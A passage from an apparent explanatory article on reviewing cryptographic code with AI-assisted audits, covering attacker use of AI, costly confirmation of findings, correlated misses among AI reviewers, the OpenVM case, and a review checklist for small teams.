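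Attackers can use the same methods. Chaliasos cites monthly counts of cryptocurrency thefts, which rose from 16 in January 2026 to a record 50 in August. Losses in August were $136 million, roughly half of July's total, and averaged about $2.7 million per theft. More thefts of smaller sums would be expected if minor targets had become easier to attack, but the counts don't show how many of the thieves used AI.

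Finding a possible flaw now often takes less work than confirming it. zkSecurity scanned more than 200 projects and got over a thousand candidate findings, too many for its staff to check. Anthropic's model took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. Defenders have to confirm a flaw before changing important code, while an attacker can try each candidate and move on when it fails.

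The models are also poor at judging severity. Of the seven CIRCL bugs, they rated four higher than Cloudflare did, one lower and two the same. Cloudflare's ratings have limits too, because its bounty programme considers the effect on its own services. It rated the bug in the coin-toss proof "low", but the bug could be more serious for another company that relies on that proof.

Several AI reviews may also be no more reliable than one. On the same news page, zkSecurity warns that checks which appear independent can fail together if they share models and tools. Suppose each of three auditors misses a certain kind of flaw 30 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it 2.7 per cent of the time. If they all run the same model and miss the same flaws, that figure could be as high as 30 per cent.

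The search for bugs in OpenVM suggests that using different models isn't enough. zkSecurity tried one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then their successors, and all four missed the critical flaw. zkSecurity's own tool found it in a scan that took more than nine and a half hours. That tool can use whichever models are best at the time, so its method may have mattered more than the model. It compared the code with the published research behind it, whereas the simpler setups examined modules largely in isolation. A buyer should therefore ask whether two auditors use different methods, as well as which models they use. At least one reviewer should be a person who didn't use the model that wrote the code.

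### Review on a small budget

Few small teams can afford a long specialist audit, and none can organise a competition. They can reduce the amount that needs review by using standards wherever they exist. An outside expert can read a two-page description of the remaining part in a day, and may find the kind of design error that no later test would reveal. A team can run an AI scan for much less than Anthropic spent on HAWK, but should allow time to check the findings. Tests with two accounts or deliberately false inputs cost almost nothing.

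Chaliasos considers most audits more than three years old almost worthless, even if the code hasn't changed, because attack methods have improved. That seems broadly right for a one-off audit of a custom design, though he works for a company that sells audits. It doesn't hold for AES or HMAC, because cryptographers have kept attacking them, and each year without a practical break adds to the evidence that they are secure. A small team that adopts them benefits from that work for free.

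### Review checklist

A builder can work through this list in order. A customer or manager can ask for the evidence in the second column.

| Step | Evidence that it is done | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write the claim | One page naming what the check refuses, what the attacker can do and how many queries a break should take | Leaks or routes that nobody thought of |
| Compare with standards | A reason why each custom part needs to exist | Mistakes in the code around the standard |
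| Publish the design, or show all of it to reviewers | A dated version that matches the running code | Nobody reads it |
| Commission analysis | A report with names, dates, scope and exclusions | Flaws in the excluded parts; later changes |
| Run hostile tests | Results for false proofs, copied items, two unrelated accounts and every route to the service | Attacks that need new ideas |
| Open a test target | A planted secret, weakened versions and a record of how much people tried | Differences from the real service |
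| Offer a bounty | Written rules, a promise not to sue and payment for any contradiction of the claim | Silence from lack of interest; a flood of false reports |
| Handle reports | A named person who asks for scripts, reproduces the result and compares it with the claim | Low ratings for flaws whose use is not yet obvious |
| Publish fixes | Affected versions, a new test, a search for similar bugs and a list of who has upgraded | Old copies that stay in use |
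| Repeat the review | A date for the next one, and an earlier one after any optimisation or change of model, cloud or login | Reviewers who share the same tools and blind spots |
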